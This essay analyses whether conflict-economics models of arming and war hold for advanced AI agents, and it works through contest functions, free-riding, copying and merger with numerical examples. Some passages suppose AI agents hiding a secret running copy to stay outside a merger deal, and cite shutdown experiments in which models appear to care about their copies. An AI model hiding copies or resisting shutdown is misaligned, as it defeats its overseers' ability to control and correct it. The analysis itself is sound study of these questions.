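# Do the assumptions of conflict economics hold for advanced AI agents?

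## What do economic models of arming predict, and what do they assume?

Conflict economics studies rivals who can get goods either by producing them or by taking them from someone else. Standard economic theory covers only production and voluntary trade. It assumes that property is secure and that enforcing contracts is free, so nobody in its models has a use for weapons. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) dates the first formal model of the choice between producing and taking to 1954, when the economist Trygve Haavelmo published one that his colleagues ignored. It credits Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman with most of the revival that began around 1990.

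Conflict economics now covers more than weapons. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, a manuscript still under revision in April 2026, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) define conflict as an interaction in which the parties pay for inputs that work against each other, unlike a baker's flour and oven, which work together. Two armies fit this definition, as do opposing legal teams in a lawsuit, because much of what one side spends only cancels what the other side spends. The definition doesn't require violence, so two countries that arm for decades without fighting are in conflict the whole time.

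Hirshleifer, Grossman and their successors wrote about people and states. Advanced AI agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals for long periods with little human direction, could differ from both. They might inspect one another's code, copy themselves, merge their goals, or bind themselves to promises in ways that no government can. Any of these abilities could change how much rivals arm, or whether they fight, but only if it affects an assumption that the economists' predictions depend on.

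### Producing or arming

Suppose two parties each have an endowment R of resources, such as labour, land and machines. Each party divides its endowment between production, which economists call "butter", and arming, which they call "guns" and write as G. Arming covers everything a party spends on taking from the other or defending against it. One unit of resources yields one unit of goods or one unit of arms. As Skaperdas (2005) points out in *Anarchy*, both parties would put everything into production if property were perfectly secure, because neither values arms for their own sake.

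Now take the security away. Everything the two parties produce goes into a single pot, and arms decide who gets it. The rule that turns arms into chances of winning is the contest function, and the version that most models use is

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where p₁ is party 1's chance of winning the whole pot. When m equals 1, that chance is simply party 1's share of all the arms: 60 units against 40 give it a 60 per cent chance, and so do 6 against 4, because only the ratio matters. The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. At m = ½ the same 60 against 40 gives only about 55 per cent. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Economists have other contest functions to choose from, and the choice matters, but this one is the workhorse.

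Party 1 expects to end up with its chance of winning times the size of the pot:

V₁ = p₁ × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

Party 1's arms, G₁, appear in both factors. More arms raise p₁ but shrink the pot, because resources used for arms can't be used to produce goods. Party 1 does best by arming until the gain from raising p₁ with one more unit of arms would equal the loss from shrinking the pot.

The gain is the rise in p₁ multiplied by the pot. Differentiating the contest function gives the rise in p₁ per extra unit of arms:

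m·G₁ᵐ⁻¹·G₂ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)²

The cost is one unit of goods missing from the pot, and party 1 feels that loss only if it wins, so the expected cost is p₁. Party 1 therefore stops arming where

[m·G₁ᵐ⁻¹·G₂ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)²] × (2R − G₁ − G₂) = p₁

Party 2 faces the mirror image of this condition. Since the two are identical, look for an outcome in which both choose the same amount, G. Each then has an even chance, so p₁ = ½. The long fraction collapses to m/(4G), and the pot is 2(R − G). The condition becomes

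(m / 4G) × 2(R − G) = ½

Multiplying both sides by 2G leaves m(R − G) = G, and solving for G gives

G = mR / (m + 1)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this is the model's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose each party has resources of R = 100 and decisiveness is m = 1. Each then puts 50 into arms and 50 into production, which creates a pot of 100, and each expects to get 50 units of goods. With secure property, each would have had 100. Neither side gains an advantage from its arms, because they balance. If m is only ½, the loss is smaller, and each party puts about 33 into arms and ends with about 67.

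The table shows why the two parties don't stay unarmed. It gives party 1's expected goods for several levels of its own arms (rows) and its rival's (columns). If neither is armed, they split the goods evenly.

| Party 1's arms | Rival has 0 | Rival has 10 | Rival has 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 199 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 190 | 90 | 23 |
| 35 | 165 | 121 | 47 |
| 50 | 150 | 117 | 50 |
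| 70 | 130 | 105 | 47 |

If the rival has no arms, party 1 can take the whole pot with a single unit and nearly double its goods. The rival has the same incentive, so mutual disarmament, the best outcome for the two together, is the least stable point in the table. A modest arms limit does not hold either. Suppose both promise to stop at 10, which would leave them with 90 each. Party 1 then does best by going to about 35, the rival's best response to 35 is about 49, and party 1's best response to 49 is very nearly 50. Once both are at 50, neither gains by changing. A party that went up to 70 would win more often, but the pot would be smaller.

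In the same model, rivals with unequal resources can end up with equal shares. If one party has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, both still arm with 50, and each expects 50 units of goods. The poor party puts five-sixths of its resources into arms, and the rich one little more than a third. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power: the poorer side has less to gain from producing and more to gain from taking. A more productive party can even end up with less than its rival. Suppose each party has 100 units of resources, but party 1 can make two units of goods from each. Party 1 now gives up two units of goods for every unit of arms, so it arms less than party 2, about 44 against 62, and expects to get about 62 of the 150 units of goods that the two produce. With secure property, it would have had 200. Skaperdas connects this with the poor steppe peoples who overran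 richer settled empires from Rome to China, though he also warns that higher productivity does not always mean less power, in the mathematics or in history.

### Arming without fighting

The analysis so far applies whether or not the parties fight. p₁ can be party 1's chance of winning a war, or the share of the goods it gets in a division that both sides accept because they can see each other's arms. The models separate these two cases by adding a second stage. Both parties first arm, then negotiate over the goods, and they fight if either abandons the negotiation.

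Fighting usually destroys part of what the parties are fighting over. The share that survives is φ. In the running example the pot is 100, so if φ is 0.8, a war would leave 80 and each side would expect to get 40. A settlement, meaning a division both sides agree to without fighting, can give each of them 50, so both prefer to settle. Either side could start a war without the other's agreement, but neither has a reason to in this example.

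Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that expecting peace does not reduce arming when the settlement divides the goods according to the odds of winning. Parties arm with 50 each whether they expect a war or a settlement. The surviving share φ multiplies both the gain from an extra unit of arms and its cost, so it cancels out of the condition that determines how much they arm. Parties that expect a settlement still arm because arms strengthen their bargaining position. A party's threat point is what it would expect to get if talks failed, and a party with fewer arms has a weaker threat point and must accept less. Some other rules for dividing the goods would reduce arming, though most of them would not reduce it to zero.

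Arming and fighting are therefore separate quantities. In the example, each side spends 50 units on arming and would lose another 10 by fighting. More fighting can also go with less arming. In a two-period version of the model, a war now can be attractive because the victor will have nobody left to arm against later.

### What the derivation assumes

The result G = mR/(m + 1) needs six assumptions, and they do quite different jobs.

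The models assume that each party is a unitary actor, with one set of goals and one decision to make. Garfinkel and Skaperdas allow the parties to be tribes or nations, but they set aside every problem of getting the members to act together. Without this assumption, there is no single V₁ to maximise and no single actor to choose G₁. The assumption also fixes the number of parties, which is an input to the contest function. Models that treat group members as separate actors predict different amounts of arming, because members who win a prize together may then fight over how to share it.

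The derivation assumes that each party maximises expected utility, which means that it weighs every outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. This assumption implies that a party arms until gain equals cost, and it lets each side work out what the other will do. The derivation also assumes self-interest, because V₁ counts only party 1's own goods. A party could maximise expected utility perfectly and still care about its rival's losses, which would change the result. Economists treat self-interest as the natural starting point, but it is still a claim about what the parties value.

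Risk neutrality means that a party values an even chance of 100 units the same as 50 units for certain. This lets p₁ stand for either a probability or a share without changing the algebra. Skaperdas calls it a strong assumption that modellers adopt for convenience. Risk-averse parties would have an extra reason to prefer a settlement to a war, even a war that destroyed nothing. The equality between the party with 140 and the party with 60 would also no longer hold, and the richer side would usually have the advantage.

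The models assume that both parties know the contest function and that it stays the same throughout. The left-hand side of the condition comes entirely from the function's slope, so the predicted amount of arming is only as accurate as the function. There is little empirical support for the function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions, in contrast to the production functions that economists fit to data. The "half of everything" in the example comes from setting m = 1, not from measuring a real rivalry.

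Each party starts with a fixed endowment, R, which it uses once. Neither can invest or grow its endowment, or seize the other's. This reduces the problem to a single calculation and leaves out any future value of winning now.

Finally, the models assume that no one can enforce a contract on arms. This assumption enters where party 1 takes G₂ as given when it chooses G₁. With an enforceable contract, the two parties would choose G₁ and G₂ together, agree to set both to zero, and have 100 each. Skaperdas treats the lack of enforceable contracts as the starting point of the whole approach. Without a court or police force above them, the parties must enforce any agreement themselves, as a last resort with the arms that the agreement was meant to abolish.

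Enforcement in practice is a matter of degree. In a model that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, law or custom secures some fraction of income, and the rivals contest only the rest, each paying for its own arms. Suppose total income is 200 and the contested part is divided in proportion to the parties' arms. If none of the income is secure, each side spends 50 on arms and keeps 50, as in the running example. If half is secure, split equally between the two sides, each spends 25 and keeps 75. Partial security is probably the best way to reconcile the baseline, in which half of all income goes to arms, with observed military spending. According to the statistics that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite, world military spending in 2023 was a little over 2 trillion dollars, or about 2.3 per cent of world output. The baseline assumes that all income is contested, but some of states' income is secure even though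 they have no government above them.

### Where private information comes in

The list does not include private information, meaning facts about strength or willingness to fight that only one side knows. In the baseline model, both parties know R, m and the contest function, so each can correctly work out exactly how many arms the other will have. They arm because neither can commit itself not to, rather than because either misjudges the other's intentions or fears a hidden plan. Fearon, a political scientist, took a similar position in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In his model, the waste arises because spending on deterrence makes the status quo less valuable, which makes each state more of a danger to the other. It does not come from uncertainty about whether the other state wants more territory.

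Private information belongs to a separate question, which is why armed parties fight when they could settle. The standard treatment is Fearon's earlier article, *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War is costly, so there should be some division that both sides would prefer to fighting, and Fearon looked for what could stop rational leaders from finding it. In his example, two players bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split between $31 and $69. But if each is certain that it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split satisfies both. Talking may not resolve this, because a party that claims to be strong may only be trying to get a better deal. One explanation for war is therefore private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the inability to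 commit. A rising power may be unable to promise credibly that it will not exploit its strength later, so its rival attacks while it still can. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but found that explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that these disputes are commitment problems too.

The inability to commit is the reason for arming and one of the reasons for fighting, whereas private information mainly explains fighting. If agents could see everything about each other, that would remove private information, one of Fearon's two causes of war, but leave the baseline amount of arming unchanged, because the baseline already assumes openness. Openness could even increase arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a 2003 model by the economist Karl Wärneryd in which two rivals who both know what the prize is worth can arm more heavily than they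 would if only one of them knew.

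## Who counts as one actor when agents can copy themselves or merge?

The result G = mR/(m + 1) depends on treating each party as a single actor, but no tribe, firm or state is one. Members of human groups rely on one another to pay for arms, so the group arms less than a single actor would. Leaders often gain more from a war than their people do, which makes fighting more likely. AI agents might avoid both problems or have worse versions of them, depending largely on what counts as the agent.

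### Free-riders and ambitious leaders

Allies who will share a prize each have a reason to let the others buy the arms. Economists call this free-riding, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas model its effect on conflict. In their model, unlike in the baseline, the prize is a fixed amount that nobody produces, so arms cost their owner something but don't change the size of the prize. The figures below come from applying the model's conditions to an invented case with four identical agents, a prize of 100 units and decisiveness of m = 1, which means that each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms.

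Suppose that all four compete separately. Write T for the arms of all four together and g for the arms of one. An extra unit of arms raises that agent's chance of winning by (T − g)/T². The agent stops arming when this rise, multiplied by the value of winning, equals the one unit that the arms cost:

[(T − g) / T²] × 100 = 1

The agents are identical, so each one's spending g is a quarter of the total T, and the left-hand side becomes 75/T. This must equal 1, so T is 75. Each agent spends 18.75 for a one-in-four chance of winning 100, so its expected net gain is 6.25.

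If the agents instead form two pairs, and the winning pair splits the prize equally, victory is worth only 50 to each member, but each still bears the full cost of any arms it buys. Each pair has half of all the arms, so the condition becomes 25/T = 1, and total spending falls to 25. Each agent's expected payoff is now 18.75, three times as much as before. Free-riding hurts a group whose rivals don't suffer from it, but all the groups waste less on arms when it affects every one of them.

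But an equal split is a contract that someone has to enforce. If nobody does, the two winners arm against each other in a second contest for the 100. Each spends 25 on that contest and has an expected net gain of 25. Winning the first contest is therefore worth only 25 to each agent, and the two pairs together spend 12.5 on it. The second contest adds 50, for a total of 62.5. An alliance of all four that fought over the spoils would spend 75, the same as four agents with no alliance.

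Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that an alliance of everyone is commonly unstable in models of this kind. A member that leaves can arm for itself and keep the whole prize if it wins. Suppose four agents are peacefully sharing 100, with 25 each, and one leaves while the other three stay together. The deserter spends 18.75 on arms against their combined 6.25, has a three-in-four chance of winning, and can expect about 56 after subtracting its spending. Whether an agent would really leave depends on what it thinks the others will do next. If its departure leads the others to split up too, each of the four can expect only 6.25.

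A group can also fail to act as a single actor because its leader's stakes differ from the group's. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) define political bias as a decision-maker's share of the country's gains from a war divided by their share of its wealth at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the whole country would. A general who would win personal power from a victory has a bias above 1, while an elected leader who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1.

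In one of their examples, two countries have 100 units of wealth each and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's wealth. A country that attacks can expect to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 plus half of 40), so an unbiased leader stays at peace and a leader with a bias above 1.5 prefers to attack. The other country can try to buy peace. An unbiased leader would pay up to 10, which is just enough to satisfy an aggressor with a bias of 3. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment prevents the war, even though both know the odds.

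Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make payments and the recipient can bind itself to peace. Fearon's main causes of war, private information and the inability to commit, apply to states that act as single actors. Leader bias is a further cause that requires neither. In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country's odds of winning depend on its wealth and nobody chooses how much to arm, so the model shows only how bias affects fighting.

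Citizens may even want a biased leader. In the example, a country that picks a leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without a war. Jackson and Morelli find that when such payments are possible, at least one of the two countries will choose a biased leader. But this choice can lead to war if circumstances change afterwards. If the victor could take 60 per cent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the same leader would reject the payment of 10 and fight.

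A company that sends an AI agent to bargain for it is in much the same position as those citizens, and it may be able to set the agent's goals more exactly than voters can choose a president's. Some bias could also arise unintentionally, because an agent with backup copies elsewhere has less of its own at risk than the people it acts for.

### What is the actor when software can be copied?

Nobody needs a rule for counting people, because a person's body, memory and goals stay together, but software does need one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, and these bring in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. It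 is hard to say how many AI actors are involved, because the actor could be the weights (the numbers a model learned in training, which all its copies share), each running copy, each conversation, or the whole swarm.

Arbel and colleagues, lawyers and a philosopher concerned with liability, count agents by their goals. On their view, an agent is any collection of software that acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. If the twins are instead content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, and the law must treat the pair as one agent and punish both. The same test suits conflict economics, because a threat deters an actor only if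 that actor stands to lose something by it.

Copies with the same weights do not count as one actor if their goals differ, and this can happen even when they were trained identically. Some goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. A climber who wants to stand on top of Kilimanjaro does not achieve that goal when a friend reaches the top. If an AI trained to be helpful wants users to get help, its copies share one goal and form one actor. If it wants to be the one that helps, each copy is a potential rival of the others. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown experiments which suggest that at least some current models care about their copies, but this does not show that the copies would act as one in a conflict.

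In the four-agent contest, the amount of arming depends on which of the two kinds of goal the agents have. Suppose that each pair consists of copies that share a goal. Neither copy free-rides, because each values victory at the full 100 whichever of them collects the prize. The condition becomes 50/T = 1, so the two pairs spend 50 in total, twice as much as self-interested allies who split their winnings would spend. If the copies had indexical goals and no agreement to share, they would behave like four separate agents and spend 75. Each additional copy would then add another contestant. With A equal contestants, total spending is (A − 1)/A of the prize, which is 90 with ten contestants and 99.9 with a thousand.

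Copies may also drift apart. After a month of separate work, each has memories and instructions that the others lack. Arbel and colleagues compare the puzzle of whether they are still the same agent to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one. Suppose each copy in a pair has come to value its partner's goods half as much as its own. Victory is then worth 75 to each copy, 50 for its own share and 25 for its partner's, and total spending drops from 50 to 37.5. Drift therefore reduces arming at first, as long as the copies still split their winnings peacefully. If they drift far enough to fight over the winnings, spending rises to 62.5.

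Even a single copy may not behave as one consistent actor. *The Pando Problem* points out that the same weights can support very different characters, and that fine-tuning could probably recreate one character on another model's weights. An AI's behaviour also depends heavily on context. If a system's goals change with its instructions, it has no stable payoff to maximise, and there is no reason to expect it to keep arming until gain equals cost.

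The essay also warns of the opposite mistake. Systems with similar training might coordinate without sharing a goal or exchanging a message, if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. Two agents that reason like this and expect to make identical choices would not arm at all, because each has an even chance of winning at any level of arms they both choose, so arming would use up resources without improving its odds. This peace would be fragile, because the theory is controversial and an agent that differs slightly from its rival could stop expecting a matching choice and take everything with a single unit of arms. The essay offers the idea of such coordination as an intuition and reports no experiment that tests it.

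The actor might instead be the developer and its system together. Arbel and colleagues distinguish linking an AI's actions to the human who can control them from identifying which AI did what. If a developer actually decides how its system spends resources, the two are one party, and the economists' models apply as they would to a firm with very obedient staff. If the developer has only loose control, the gap between what it wants and what the system does is another form of leader bias.

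To count actors in a conflict model, we need to know who decides how to divide an endowment between production and arms. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that could hold property, with humans as its owners and AIs running it. They argue that the AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any others might spend the resources on something else. The AIs controlling each entity's property would then act as one coherent actor. This mechanism is plausible, but it relies on courts to secure the property, and conflict economics starts from the case where no court can. Without courts, agents would have to guard both the resources and their control over them, and an ally with different goals could be as dangerous as a rival.

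### Merger

Copies may begin with the same goals, but agents that begin with different ones could try to combine their goals. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) likened two AIs that want to cooperate to a pair of corporations, which can either trade or merge. Trading involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, and the corporations miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates agency costs, the permanent expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests.

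Dai suggested that AIs could merge without the agency costs. The two would build a third AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals, and would then hand over all their information and physical assets. If U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the two AIs, numerical scores of how good each outcome is for them, the new agent would maximise

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ settle how much each side's goals count. Each AI needs to check only once, during construction, that the new agent really will pursue U. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

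A merger of this kind goes further than a treaty. Parties to a treaty keep separate goals and resources, so each has to worry about what the other will do next. A complete merger leaves one agent with one payoff to maximise and no reason to arm against itself. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. He was less confident about minds that can't hand everything to a successor but can rewrite their own goals. They could agree to adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so, but there would be no third party once only two groups remained.

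The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties assign the same probabilities to events, any policy that can't be improved for one of them without harming another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when the parties' beliefs differ. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

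If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour, but no robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities will carry it out. With equal weights, it compares 20 + 20 for a split with 30 for giving it all to one person, so it splits the cake whatever its colour. If the weights are unequal enough, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. Dai had proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities, but with equal weights that would also lead to a split.

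Critch and Russell find that the robot must change the weights over time, in effect multiplying each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what has happened. Suppose the weights start at ½ each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets the cake. Over many observations, the merged agent comes to serve whichever party predicted the world better.

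Rivals who merge on these terms take a risk that they would not face under Harsanyi's fixed weights. Bob accepted the policy because he expected a green cake. Once he sees that the cake is red, he knows the robot he helped build will give him nothing, so he has a reason to resist if he still can. Such a merger is stable only if neither side can leave. The problem would shrink if well-informed agents came to agree on the facts, but Critch and Russell assume that some disagreement remains even after each party knows exactly what the other believes.

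*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, considers people, companies or states that could jointly own one AI system. If they find it too hard to negotiate over whose goals the system will serve, each gets its own system instead. Critch warned that between states, this could lead to an arms race in military AI.

### Could real systems merge?

Dai's proposal requires combining the agents' utility functions, but nobody can write one down for any current AI system. Whatever goals these systems have are stored in billions of learned numbers, mixed up with everything else the network does. An advocate of merger can answer that the agents wouldn't need a formula, because they could bargain over the design of a joint successor, or find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and average the results. Systems whose goals were easy to separate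 out might even gain a competitive advantage, because they would have an ability to merge that other systems lacked. Researchers would need to understand neural networks far better than they do now to make any of this workable.

Dai's check during construction covers what the new agent will do, but not whether the old agents have handed over everything they own. A person can't easily sign a merger agreement and stay outside it, but a program might transfer its declared assets and leave a copy running on a computer nobody else knows about. The other side would have to keep some arms to guard against this.

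Human control is another obstacle to merging. If a developer can shut down or retrain its AI, the AI can't promise on its own what a merged successor will pursue, and a partner that no human can alter would have little reason to accept the terms. The developer would have to join the merger too. The deal would then be between two companies or two governments rather than two programs, with all the agency costs that Dai hoped to avoid.

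Even if two agents could enforce any deal, merging would still leave them with the hardest part of bargaining, which is agreeing on how much weight the merged agent gives each of their utility functions. Utility functions have no natural common scale, so the agents can't simply count them equally. If one agent's goals are much easier to satisfy, a weighted sum may direct nearly all the resources to that agent.

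Merger may still be possible. Its advocates reasonably point out that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that some of those minds may be much better at coordinating than people are. But the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will probably grow gradually and unevenly, with some agents able to merge while others can't. If so, the world could spend a long time with a few large merged agents that are still rivals, and their arming matters more than the peace that would follow a complete merger.

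### What partial merger does to arming

The four-agent contest gives a rough idea of how much these partly merged agents would arm. A merged pair acts as one contestant that values the prize at 100, so two merged pairs spend 50, just as two pairs of like-minded copies do. If all four merge, they have no rival left to arm against. The table compares these cases with the unmerged ones. Its spending figures include spending on any second contest between the winners. The last column shows which cases have a formula in Garfinkel and Skaperdas and which extend their model by counting a merged group as a single contestant.

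| How the four agents are organised | Total conflict spending | Each agent expects | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 75 | 6.25 | Published formula, own numbers |
| Two pairs that fight over the spoils | 62.5 | 9.4 | Published formula, own numbers |
| Two merged pairs | 50 | 12.5 | Own arithmetic |
| Two pairs that share equally but free-ride | 25 | 18.75 | Published formula, own numbers |
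| All merged, with equal weights | 0 | 25 | Own arithmetic |

Merging in pairs lowers spending on conflict if the agents would otherwise stand alone or fight their allies over the spoils, but doubles it if they would otherwise be free-riding allies. Most real alliances fall between these cases. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this by assuming that customs or institutions settle part of the division peacefully and the members fight over the rest. With two pairs and a prize of 100, total spending is 50 if both pairs merge. If they remain alliances, it is 25 plus 37.5 times the fraction of the winnings that allies fight over. Merging both pairs therefore saves resources only if that fraction would have been more than two-thirds.

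Competition could push free-riding allies to merge even though they all end up worse off. Suppose two pairs of allies fight over a prize worth 100, which allies share equally. Each ally values victory at 50, while a merged pair values it at 100. If neither pair merges, each member expects a net gain of 18.75. If one pair merges, it spends about 22 on arms against the alliance's 11 and wins two times in three. Its members then expect about 22 each, and the alliance's members about 11 each. If the alliance also merges, everyone expects 12.5. Each pair therefore does better by merging whatever the other does, but everyone would be better off if neither did. A group of like-minded copies would have the merged pair's advantage over a coalition of humans who rely on one another to pay for arms.

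But when four agents start out separate, two of them lose by merging if the other two don't. The contest then has three contestants that spend about 22 each. The merged pair spends less than the 37.5 its members spent in total before, because they no longer arm against each other, while the two outsiders arm more. The pair's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, and each member expects about 5.6, down from 6.25 alone. The outsiders gain, expecting about 11 each, so an agent might prefer to let others merge first. If every agent waits, they never reach the peaceful outcome at the bottom of the table. The first pair would have a better reason to merge in a contest with m above 1, where concentrated arms count for more.

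The zero in the table also assumes that arms don't affect the terms of the merger. Suppose only two agents remain, and each one's weight in the merger, and so its share of the 100, will equal its share of the arms on the day they merge. Each then faces the same calculation as in an open contest, so each spends 25 before the merger, and together they waste 50 on weapons they will never use. Four agents merging on these terms would waste 75. The merger would still spare them a war and any later arming. To prevent arming before the merger, the weights would have to depend on something no agent could improve by arming, such as what each owned at the start.

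## Does a fixed contest function fit conflict between AI agents?

All the calculations so far, including those on merger, use a contest function in which only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters. Some alternatives predict half as much arming, or none. Software also differs from guns in ways that can change the function, so it is unclear which function would describe conflict between AI agents.

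### Four contest functions

Under this ratio form, an unarmed party always loses to an armed one. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a difference form, in which only the gap between the two sides matters:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and k sets how strongly each unit of advantage affects the chance of winning. With k = 0.02, a party with 60 units against 40 wins 60 per cent of the time, just as it does under the ratio form with m = 1. But a party with 6 units against 4 has only slightly better than an even chance, and an unarmed party facing 50 units has about a one-in-four chance.

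Another version favours one side:

p₁ = ψG₁ᵐ / (ψG₁ᵐ + (1 − ψ)G₂ᵐ)

The number ψ is party 1's chance of winning when both sides have the same arms. Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret a value above ½ to mean that party 1 has better military technology or favourable geography.

The last version allows a draw:

p₁ = G₁ / (s + G₁ + G₂)

It works as if nature were a third contestant with s units of arms. If nature wins, the result is a draw and nobody takes anything. The table gives party 1's chance of winning under each function. The last column gives the result of putting each function into the baseline model with R = 100, assuming that both parties keep what they produced if there is a draw.

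| Contest function | 60 against 40 | 6 against 4 | 0 against 50 | Arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (m = 1) | 60% | 60% | 0% | 50 each |
| Difference (k = 0.02) | 60% | 51% | 27% | 50 each |
| Favours party 1 (ψ = 0.8, m = 1) | 86% | 86% | 0% | 33 and 67 |
| Allows a draw (s = 50) | 40% (draw 33%) | 10% (draw 83%) | 0% (draw 50%) | 25 each |

The ratio and difference forms both give 50 units of arms only because of the value chosen for R. Under the difference form, an extra unit of arms raises an evenly matched party's chance of winning by k/4, so each party stops arming where (k/4) × 2(R − G) = ½, which gives G = R − 1/k. Each party therefore puts its first 50 units into production and the rest into arms. If both endowments doubled to 200, each party would arm with 150 units, compared with 100 under the ratio form. If they fell to 50 or less, neither party would arm. Complete disarmament,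 which is unstable under the ratio form, would then be stable, because a party that armed slightly would only slightly improve its chance of winning. For agents whose resources grow quickly from a low base, the ratio form thus predicts that a constant share goes to arms, while the difference form predicts a share that rises from zero towards 100%.

A built-in advantage changes how much each party arms but not their total arming. The favoured party spends 33 and still wins two times in three, while its rival spends 67 trying to offset the advantage.

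The effect of draws on arming depends on what happens to each side's output in a draw. If both sides keep what they produced, each devotes (R − s)/2 to arms, so they arm less when draws are easier. If a draw instead destroyed everything, each would devote about 57 to arms in the example, to make a draw less likely. A failed software attack usually leaves the target running as before, which is closer to the first case.

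### What supports these functions?

Skaperdas derived the ratio form in 1996 from a few axioms, meaning properties that a contest might reasonably have. One is that the outcome between two parties depends only on their own arms, not on a third party's. Another is that multiplying everyone's arms by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. If adding the same amount to everyone's arms leaves the odds unchanged instead, the axioms lead to the difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014) shows that weaker versions of these axioms allow other forms. The earlier axioms let each side make only one type of investment, and *Generalized Contest Success Functions* (Rai and Sarin, 2007) extends them to several. A model of conflict between AI agents would probably need that extension, since the agents could invest in computing power, finding software flaws or stealing passwords.

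Contest functions can also come from assumptions about luck. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review a proof by Jia in which each side's arms are multiplied by a random number, and the side with the higher result wins. If the random numbers follow one particular distribution, this gives the ratio form, and luck matters less as m rises. When m is near zero the outcome is almost entirely chance, and when m is very large the better-armed side almost always wins. If the random number is added to arms instead, a suitable distribution gives the difference form.

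Jia's proof assumes that each side's luck is independent of the other's, which may not be true of two agents that run the same model on the same kind of hardware. If the same random number multiplied both sides' arms, it would cancel out, and the side with more arms would win every time, even if its lead were small.

These derivations show which assumptions lead to which function, but testing those assumptions requires data. Jia and colleagues found few attempts to estimate contest functions, and the data barely distinguish between the main candidates. Two studies from the 1960s compared the difference form with a similar alternative that assumes normally distributed luck. One mostly favoured the alternative, and the other favoured the difference form on all six of its data sets. A 1983 survey concluded that telling the two functions apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

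Effort is also hard to measure, so researchers use substitutes such as casualties or troop numbers. And it changes depending on how the contest is going. When Jia tested contest functions on professional basketball, he excluded every game where one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. An AI agent that could shift its effort within seconds would make this problem worse.

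### How much depends on decisiveness

Even within the ratio form, the prediction depends heavily on m. With R = 100, the baseline formula G = mR/(m + 1) gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with 60 against 40 | Arming by each party | Goods each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 53% | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 84% | 80 | 20 |

Two agents could therefore waste a fifth or four-fifths of their resources, depending on m, which economists have barely begun to estimate. In their 2026 manuscript, Skaperdas and Vaidya mostly set m to 1 for simplicity. They note that economists usually assume a value of 1 or less, but for a mathematical reason, because it ensures that the models have a stable outcome in which nobody needs to randomise.

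That limit matters when rivals fight over a fixed prize, because a high m can make them spend more than they expect to win. The baseline model, in which the parties produce the goods they fight over, doesn't need it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a condition for a stable outcome in that model, and the ratio form satisfies it for every positive m, so the theory doesn't rule out the bottom row of the table.

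### Attack and defence in software

Doubling both sides' arms leaves the odds unchanged under the ratio form, but software conflict may well work differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens to attackers and defenders when both invest more. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the economist Michelle Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas.)

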